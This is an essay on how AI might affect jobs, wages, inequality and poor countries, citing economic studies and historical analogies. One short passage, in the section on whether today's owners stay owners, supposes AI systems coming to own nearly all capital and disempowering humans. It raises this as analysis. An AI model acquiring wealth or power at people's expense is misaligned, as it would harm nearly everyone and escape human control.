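Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of growth that took decades to reach workers. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

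Allen's explanation resembles the capital problem in the AI scenarios. New technology raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages rose along with output. On this account, the pause was temporary but lasted longer than most people's working lives.

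Crafts (2020) disputes much of this with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He finds that output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27 percent. By 1850, output per worker was 54 percent above its 1770 level and real wages were 49 percent above theirs, so the gap had almost closed. Labour's share of income barely changed, falling from 61 percent in 1770 to 59 percent in 1840. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

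Part of the disagreement is about which prices to use. Suppose a mill pays the same wages as before, while the price of cloth falls by a fifth and the price of bread stays the same. The workers can buy only as much bread as before, but the mill must sell 25 percent more cloth to pay each of them. Living standards depend on the prices of what workers buy, while labour's share of income depends on the prices of what they produce. Allen used the cost of living for both, because better figures for output prices did not exist yet.

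Estimates of wage growth from 1780 to 1840 also differ, ranging from 12 percent to 46.5 percent. The highest comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

Even if Allen is right about wages, the pause is weak evidence of what happens when technology changes quickly. By Crafts's figures, British output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, and almost none of that growth came from steam power. The population was also growing fast, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down.

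The handloom weavers are a better test. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805 as machines took over spinning. Then the power loom replaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, or by 5.6 percent a year. In the extreme AI scenario, cognitive employment shrinks by nearly 7 percent a year, and cognitive workers make up most of the workforce rather than a single trade.

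### The China shock

A surge of imports can eliminate jobs much as a new machine does. China's manufacturing exports rose sharply after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the effect on American industry levelled off around 2010. By 2011, the United States had lost 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall to this "China shock", according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor.

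*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that the places most exposed to Chinese competition still had lower employment and income per person because of it in 2019. The United States as a whole gained slightly, mostly through cheaper goods, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*. But Autor and colleagues conclude that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of local areas, even with generous estimates of what consumers gained.

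About a decade after the China trade shock began, the exposed places started to recover strongly, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. However, the recovery came from different workers than those who had lost their jobs. They were more often young, female, immigrant or college-educated, and they typically worked in sectors that paid less than the lost factory jobs.

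Critics object to using this research to measure national losses. AEI's *You Autor Know* points out that the research mainly compares some areas with others. If a furniture town loses 1,000 jobs and a port gains 1,000, the comparison shows a large difference between them, even though the national total hasn't changed. Bertrand (2021) likewise separates the harm to particular communities, which may have been long-lasting, from the question of how much of the national decline in manufacturing the imports explain. These objections weaken the 2.4 million jobs figure more than they weaken the evidence of local harm, and the argument about fast transitions depends only on the local harm.

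AI could cause a much larger shock. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and the extreme scenario would eliminate more than 20 million cognitive jobs in under four years. Office jobs are more spread out than furniture-making was, so fewer places would lose their main employer. But a furniture worker could move to a city where businesses were hiring, while an accountant might find employers using the same AI everywhere.

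### Could falling demand shrink the economy?

Job losses could also lead to more job losses by reducing spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a spiral in which a company replaces some of its workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Other companies then sell less than they expected, so they cut costs by replacing more workers. Each company's decision is sensible on its own, but together these decisions reduce the demand that all the companies rely on.

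The spiral depends on workers spending more of their income than owners do. In Chen's model,

consumption = *c* × labour income + (1 − *c*) × capital income,

where *c* is the fraction of their income that workers spend, and is more than half. If *c* is 0.8 and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario, consumption falls from 56 to 47 percent of output. The effect could be larger because well-paid office workers do much of the spending. Chen reports that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of it.

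The model has three possible outcomes. If new human tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, the labour share doesn't fall. If they appear more slowly, the labour share may settle at a lower level. If AI improves fast enough, the spiral becomes self-sustaining and the labour share falls to zero unless the government intervenes.

Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast. The last outcome has weak support. In the equations, falling sales speed up automation only when they are below what companies expected, so the extra pressure disappears once companies lower their expectations. The derivation of the danger point also appears to contain a mistake, because in its main equation faster displacement makes the labour share more stable, not less.

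Economists usually reply that a shortage of demand corrects itself, or that a central bank can correct it. When AI lowers a company's costs, the company either cuts its prices, which leaves customers with money for other things, or makes larger profits. Its owners can spend these profits or save them. Banks and markets pass savings on to companies that want to invest, for instance in data centres. If people try to save more than companies want to invest, interest rates tend to fall, which encourages borrowing. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate, and it has less reason to worry about inflation if AI is pushing prices down.

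The extreme scenario partly supports this reply. If output without AI is 100, consumption in Chen's formula is 56. With AI, output is 132 and consumption is 62, so people buy more in total even though workers' share has fallen. Investment and government spending would have to rise from 44 to 70 to absorb the rest. That is a huge increase, but the scenario also requires a lot of new equipment, so while companies are building it, a shortage of capital seems more likely than a shortage of demand.

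The reply is less convincing if the shock is sudden. Interest rates can't fall far below zero, companies may postpone investment when their customers disappear, and debts don't shrink when prices fall. A household that earns $8,000 a month and pays $3,000 on its mortgage has $5,000 left for everything else. If its income falls by 10 percent, the amount left falls by 16 percent, to $4,200. If many such households stopped paying their mortgages at once, banks might cut lending to everyone else, and a recession could follow even though the economy could produce more than ever. Lower interest rates could eventually restore total spending, but a laid-off accountant would still need time to qualify as an electrician.

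## Whether AI has displaced workers so far

Use of AI at work has spread quickly since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI may already have displaced some workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. This shortfall doesn't prove that AI displaced workers, since the researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

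Comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't gives better evidence. Suppose bookkeeping employment falls by 8 percent while plumbing employment rises by 2 percent. AI might explain the 10-point gap if both occupations had been growing at the same rate before, and if nothing else, such as a change in interest rates, hurt bookkeepers more than plumbers. Gaps in hiring, pay, productivity or the labour share would be evidence under the same conditions.

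Researchers measure exposure to AI either by rating which tasks it could do or by counting what people ask it to do. The choice of measure affects which workers count as most exposed. Crane and Soto (2026) compared two popular measures in *AI and Coder Employment* and found that only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth on one were also in the most exposed fifth on the other. But both measures rank programmers as highly exposed.

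### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence of displacement in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They find no general displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

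Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89, instead of the 110 there would be if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall of 19 percent is up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

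Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and don't appear in those where people mostly use it for help with their work. They are also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

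Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in a sample that goes back to 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

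Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains up to half of it. The 8-point gap is also small enough to be due to chance. The data can't show whether adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, or correctly removes the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

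The pandemic hiring boom is a weaker explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The decline had erased the earlier gain by late 2022. If companies had only been correcting their earlier hiring, it should have stopped then, but it has continued for more than three years.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample has too many large firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it. So it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure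 to the whole country.

### Programmers

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, study workers of all ages in jobs that require a lot of programming. There were 5.8 million of these "coders" in 2022, about 3.7 percent of American workers. Their number grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT was released and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders stopped growing. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. If a company with 100 employees, 40 of them coders, grows to 120, it should have 48 coders. If it has only 44, something specific to coders accounts for the missing four.

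By this method, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it otherwise would have. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than expected. The least exposed occupations show no consistent slowdown.

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Coder employment is still rising, and many people who would have become coders probably found other work. Some may be self-employed, which the method can't capture, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

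It is also uncertain whether AI caused the slowdown. The gap widens noticeably only in mid-2024, after companies had time to see what AI could do, but a statistical test dates the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. A tax change that year also made software developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct research costs immediately. However, the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less. More worryingly, about half of the results lose statistical significance when Crane and Soto make their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller.

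Even a real loss of coding jobs could be temporary. Crane and Soto test their method on bank tellers, whose numbers stayed flat from about 1980 while banks expanded. The method correctly shows that something, presumably the cash machine, reduced the number of tellers a bank needed. It doesn't capture that cash machines also made branches cheaper to open, and each new branch needed some tellers. Cheaper software could likewise lead companies to order much more of it.

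### Studies that find little or no effect

The strongest evidence against displacement comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard report in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that the surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. In the latest version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they find that most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers reported being more productive, but neither earnings nor hours changed measurably. They can rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces.

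The result also holds for early-career jobs and intensive users, so it is hard to reconcile with the American findings. Timing explains only part of the difference, because the American gap has grown since 2024 but was already large in the ADP data by then. Employers may also have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss that. Or much of the American gap may have other causes, in which case the Danish study is the better guide to what chatbots had done by 2024.

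The Budget Lab at Yale studied whether the mix of occupations in the US workforce has changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The researchers instead found broad stability over the first 33 months, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. This is good evidence against a large shock up to mid-2025, but weak evidence against smaller ones, since 500,000 lost coding jobs would be only 0.3 percent of American jobs.

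Some companies appear to be replacing labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the businesses most exposed to AI spend 3 cents on it for every dollar of labour they replace. According to the paper, this doesn't show that total employment has fallen, because demand for other workers could grow faster.

### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs chatbots do best. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such declines between 2009 and the start of that run.

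Call-centre employment began to decline in rich countries first. In middle-income countries, it used to rise and fall with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring is therefore unlikely to be the explanation.

Most of the workers who change jobs don't move into better-paid work. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of them move into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

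The Philippines seems to be a counterexample to this. Employment in its call-centre industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. One explanation is that AI makes customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. Another is that the work is moving from countries such as the United States, where large companies have cut thousands of support jobs. In that case, the industry could be growing in the Philippines while shrinking worldwide.

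The Philippine figures are also weak evidence about AI because they start six years before ChatGPT, so nearly all the growth could have come before 2023. They still show that chatbots had not caused a collapse by 2025, even in a country that specialises in this work.

### What the national figures show

The newest US figures for the economy as a whole are mixed:

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
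|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.8% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, as first reported |
| Growth in real hourly pay | 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Less than half the growth in output per hour |
| Labour share | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Unemployment | 4.0% in November 2026 | 4.1% in October |

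The productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) and an earlier release. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone. But single-quarter figures are unreliable. The Bureau has just revised the second quarter's rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

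Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That improvement began three years before ChatGPT, and growth has slowed over the past year while AI has spread, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

AI's effect on productivity may be too small to see. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. In their most cautious scenario, they assume AI made that work 35 percent more productive, which would raise total productivity by about 0.5 percent. Spread over three and a half years, that is 0.14 percentage points a year, far less than a routine revision to one quarter's growth rate.

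The record low in the labour share is consistent with automation, but the share was falling for decades before generative AI existed. (The 53.0 percent figure and the 60 percent in the scenarios for 2030 are measured differently, so the difference between them isn't a sudden drop.) To isolate AI's effect, economists would have to show that the labour share is falling faster in industries more exposed to AI.

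The unemployment rate is an even poorer guide. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the rate fell in November although employers cut 6,000 jobs. The labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, and economists cite retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons. The rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work. Even if all 500,000 missing coders were unemployed, the rate would be only 0.3 percentage points higher.

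AI is also creating jobs. Annualised spending on data-centre construction reached $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). This has helped construction firms add 95,000 jobs and factories add 101,000 in 2026, after both cut jobs in 2025. These gains partly offset any office job losses in the overall employment figures, and they could end when the building boom ends.

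### A small effect or an early one

Weak effects on the whole economy would fit either a modest technology or the first years of a large change. Suppose AI had eliminated 0.1 percent of jobs by the end of 2024, 0.2 percent by 2025 and 0.4 percent by 2026. If the losses kept doubling, they would reach 6.4 percent by 2030, but if they levelled off, they might never exceed 0.5 percent. The figures up to 2026 are the same in both cases. The three scenarios for 2030 also hardly differ before 2027.

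Companies also have reasons to adjust slowly. AI as Normal Technology points out that firing experienced people is expensive and loses knowledge that helps a company use AI well. Normal turnover also shrinks the workforce within a few years anyway. In Denmark, employers reorganised tasks and gave workers new duties such as overseeing AI, but pay and hours did not visibly change.

Some future observations would help to tell the two cases apart:

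| What to watch | If AI's effect is small | If a large change has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in young workers' employment | Stops growing | Keeps growing as AI improves |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Keep their jobs and pay | Face more layoffs or falling pay |
| Output per worker in exposed industries | Grows at about its old rate | Speeds up |
| People who lose exposed jobs | Find similar work in the usual time | Take longer, because similar jobs are disappearing too |

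So far, only the evidence in the first row clearly supports a large change. For the second row, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but find nothing similar in their own data. Layoffs will be more informative than the number of exposed workers in their late twenties, which may fall in the next few years simply because the young people companies didn't hire are getting older.

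Output per worker could be the most useful measure, because it helps separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand. Companies that need fewer programmers because AI writes the code should produce at least as much software as before, whereas if they are hiring fewer because customers are spending less, software production should slow too. This measure will miss companies that have stopped hiring because they expect better AI, since they would have fewer new programmers but no extra output yet.

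## Who would own the growth

If workers came to receive only a small share of income, most people's living standards would depend on what they owned or what others gave them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would then become increasingly concentrated. In the past, they say, saving by the rich also raised wages, which limited inequality. Under full automation it would no longer do so, and those who saved more or earned higher returns would pull further ahead every year.

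### Why extra capital used to help workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned more per dollar than smaller ones, probably because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

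Trammell and Patel accept these facts but think Piketty drew the wrong conclusion about the past. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Similarly, when owners add machines faster than the number of workers grows, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives a third of income, and the amount of capital per worker then doubles:

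| Elasticity | Total income of owners | Total wages | New capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −28% | +44% | 20% |
| 2 | +61% | +14% | 41% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the owners as a group lose by saving more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supports a low elasticity for the US economy. Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce but received a smaller share of income. However, both governments regulated capital heavily at the time, which could explain the smaller share.

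Once machines can do everything workers do, adding a machine no longer requires adding a worker. Trammell and Patel therefore think that Piketty, though wrong about the past, will probably be right about the future.

### From unequal wages to unequal wealth

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If a quarter of the population owned everything in equal parts and everyone else owned nothing, the Gini coefficient for wealth would be 0.75. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

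| | Gini coefficient | Equivalent to equal division among |
|---|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 | 58% of people |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 25% of people |
| Shares in public companies | over 0.9 | fewer than 10% of people |

The wealth figure is uncertain. The essay originally gave 0.83, from a bank's report that has since gone offline.

If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest coefficient Trammell and Patel find for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

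Rich and poor people hold different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population has about half of its wealth in property, mostly family homes, which contribute nothing to making computers or robots. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation, and the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1 percent.

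### Why the gap could keep widening

Suppose two families each own $500,000 of capital, which pays them 10 percent a year. One family spends half of this income and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The other spends 30 percent and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 7 percent. Each family also earns $60,000 a year in wages and spends all of it. Wages grow by 7 percent a year, roughly as they would if workers kept their share of a growing economy.

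The table shows the thriftier family's income as a multiple of the other's, first with these wages and then without any:

| Years from now | With wages | Without wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 44 |

With wages, the thriftier family never earns more than 1.83 times as much as the other, because both receive the same growing pay. Without wages, the gap grows without limit, and after 50 years the families have incomes of about $570,000 and $1.5 million. Both are far richer than when they started, but a third family that began with no wealth would still have no income, however thrifty it was.

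If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest it might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar future, in which equally good AI advisers give everyone the same return and the distribution of wealth stops changing.

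Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal, because the fastest-growing companies often don't sell shares to the public. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Outsiders can't judge a secret algorithm as easily as they can count a steelmaker's furnaces, and a company that published its algorithm would be giving it to competitors. Large investors can afford to investigate such companies, but small ones can't. For instance, when Trammell and Patel wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American saving through an employer's retirement plan could not.

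AI might also make such companies easier to value, or help small savers to pool their money. Trammell and Patel accept this but don't expect it to close the gap in returns completely. Even if it did, different saving habits would be enough to make families' wealth diverge, as in the example.

Fortunes have also changed hands because poor people founded successful companies and rich heirs squandered their inheritance. If AI did the work of founders, people without capital would lose that route to wealth. Rich families could use trusts to stop their descendants from spending the money. Young people, who now save from their wages, would depend on whatever their parents chose to give them.

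### Whether capital would receive everything

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly increase capital's share of income, but argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the share need not approach 100 percent. For that to happen while people still earned wages, capital would have to grow without limit.

People add to the stock of capital only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to spend their money. Albrecht puts the compensation for waiting at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware can lose 30 percent of its value in a year, mainly because better hardware replaces it, so an investment might have to earn at least 33 percent a year. A $100 million automated factory that made $40 million of goods a year, like the one in the growth example, would pass this test, but one that made $30 million would not. If new investments stopped passing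 it as capital accumulated, capital's share might level off at 70 or 80 percent.

Rapid obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than this calculation suggests. When hardware loses value quickly because new hardware is better or cheaper, each dollar of savings also buys more productive capacity every year. A shortage of land or energy would be a more lasting limit.

Inequality could also become extreme well before capital's share reached 100 percent. Capital now receives about 40 percent of US income. If that income is as unequal as wealth, it accounts for 0.30 of today's Gini coefficient of 0.42, and wages for the other 0.12. If capital received 80 percent, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.64, slightly above South Africa's record. In his later essay for Forethought, Trammell adds that a labour share below 5 percent, or one that depended on a few star entertainers, would have much the same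 effect on inequality as a share of zero.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a heavy, progressive global tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, and governments take half of every return. Investments then have to earn 10 percent before tax, so companies build fewer machines, each worker produces less and wages fall. Making the tax global wouldn't prevent this, because people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

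Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but consider it worthwhile if people want to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages. The objection weakens as wages become a small part of income, because a modest payment from the tax could then more than replace the lost pay.

### How poor countries could lose their way to catch up

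Many poor countries have grown by combining cheap labour with foreign machines and methods. Suppose a clothing factory employs 400 people and earns $10 million a year after paying for everything except wages. If it pays its workers $20,000 each, the owner keeps $2 million. If it moves to a country where workers earn $3,000, the owner keeps $8.8 million. The higher profit attracts more factories, which compete for workers and push up wages.

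If robots did the sewing, the owner would no longer save on wages by moving the factory. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil and minerals could help some countries, and American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only a small share of the world's income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in developing countries.

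Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that some countries could become poorer in absolute terms, because AI may reduce demand for the cheap labour and raw materials they export. A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers, but no world government exists to do the same between countries.

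Selling services online might not work for developing countries that hope to skip factories and move straight from farming to office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* points out that AI able to work as a remote employee would probably cost much less than people in those countries.

Poor countries might keep their advantage in physical work for longer. Latham-Proença, in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It would save money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would become cheaper than the worker in Lilongwe after about 14 years.

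The same low wages would delay the benefits of automation. In Latham-Proença's main scenario, rich countries automate nearly everything within 15 years and end up growing by about 18 percent a year. Developing countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This result assumes that robots can do most physical work. Latham-Proença accepts that if they couldn't, developing countries could specialise in that work and the delay would matter much less.

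The assumption that poor countries would eventually complete the same path may be too optimistic. GDP per person in Britain, the first industrial country, was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

AI could also bring wages in rich and poor countries closer together while their total incomes moved apart. *What will AI do to global inequality* uses a simple trade model in which AI replaces workers with a formal education but not other workers. Educated workers lose their pay advantage, and because rich countries have more of them, average wages converge. But rich countries own most of the AI, and the profits more than make up for their lost wages. To keep the income gap from widening, poor countries would have to receive about two-thirds of AI's profits, but they currently own a low single-digit percentage of AI capital. If competition forced AI companies to charge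 little more than their costs, however, most of the gains would go to users everywhere.

AI might also help poor countries by spreading knowledge, as Amodei hopes. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that access to AI won't be enough for poor countries to catch up unless AI makes it easier to learn and apply new knowledge in the places where this is hardest. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that AI use in developing economies has so far mostly been limited to a small group of professionals, and that countries where English isn't an official language face an extra barrier.

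### Whether today's owners would stay the owners

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they take the most important things for granted. They assume that people survive, keep most of the capital, and manage it sensibly despite AI being far more intelligent, and that property rights hold for fortunes of any size. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything. He thinks AI systems that couldn't own property would find it hard to do business.

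Owners of older kinds of capital have fallen behind when new kinds appeared. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) gives the example of industrialists, who started with much less wealth than landowners but soon overtook them because factories earned higher returns than land. AI could likewise create new kinds of capital that today's shareholders don't own.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's richest families will own the wealth of the future. It is less reassuring about inequality, because the industrialists were themselves a small group of owners who replaced another. And if AI systems became the new owners, nearly everyone would lose, including the rich. Trammell and Patel present their argument as conditional on capital driving growth and people still owning that capital.

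### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

Some people think extreme inequality would be acceptable if nobody were poor. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his current wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people's fear of joining a "permanent underclass".

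In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold and share prices kept pace, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People without savings could be as well off as they are now if others gave them 1 percent of all wealth, because that 1 percent would equal all the wealth that exists today. In the United States, the government already redistributes about 25 percent of income, and charity another 2 percent. Alexander accepts that people who lost their jobs early could suffer badly before the growth arrived.

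The calculation shows that ending poverty would be affordable, but not that anyone would pay for it. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares, so they would depend on other people's generosity or their own votes. One percent might also buy less than it seems to, because rich people could bid up the price of land and other things that remain scarce.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that wealth might buy longer life as well as luxuries. If medicine and computing could extend life almost without limit, someone with a thousand times the resources might live about a thousand times as long. The post also warns that people who expect AI to freeze the distribution of wealth have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains.

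Mowshowitz takes more seriously the objection that great wealth soon brings power. The owners could then use that power to block even the small transfers that Alexander's calculation requires.

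## Whether taxes and transfers could share the gains

A much richer economy could afford to compensate everyone who lost income to AI. That would require the gains to be large enough, and governments to be able to collect part of them and choose to pay that money out. The optimists' evidence is strongest on the size of the gains and weakest on whether governments would pay.

### How large a transfer workers would need

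*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates how far the labour share could fall without reducing workers' total income. It assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, the economy after ten years is (1.05/1.02)^10, or 1.34, times as large as it would have been. Workers would then need 60/1.34, or about 45 percent, of output to earn as much as they would have without AI. At 10 percent growth, the economy is 2.13 times as large and 28 percent is enough.

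If the labour share falls further than that, workers need a transfer to make up the difference:

transfer (share of GDP) = 60% / (GDP relative to no-AI path) − actual labour share.

Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI:

| View of AI | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist, such as Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist, such as Tabarrok himself | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
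| Technological optimist, such as Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

The technological optimist expects AI to displace three-quarters of labour income, yet a transfer of about a twentieth of GDP would make up for workers' losses. The transfer is small partly because it only brings workers back to what they would have earned without AI. The owners of capital therefore keep the entire gain, and their income is still about 3.8 times what it would have been without AI. Giving workers 60 percent of the larger economy would instead take a transfer of 37 percent of GDP.

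### Why weak productivity gains are the hardest case

Tabarrok's figures treat workers as one group, so a builder's raise can cancel out an accountant's loss. Korinek and colleagues calculate the cost of compensating only the cognitive workers. In their extreme scenario for 2030, total labour income hardly changes, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less than they would without AI. Making up that loss would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on pensions and health insurance for older people through Social Security and Medicare.

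In the variation of the substantial scenario with heavier automation and scarce capital, GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that increase.

That doesn't mean the winners would keep only 16 percent of their gain. Suppose the economy would have produced $100 without AI and produces $107.20 with it. Cognitive workers lose about $6, so everyone else gains about $13.20 and would have to give up $6 of it. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

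| Case | Rise in GDP from AI | Transfer, share of GDP | Share of the winners' gain it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 1% | 2.7% | about 70% |
| Much automation, weak productivity | 7% | 5.6% | 46% |
| Extreme scenario | 32% | 9% | 27% |
| Technological optimist | 113% | 5.3% | 9% |

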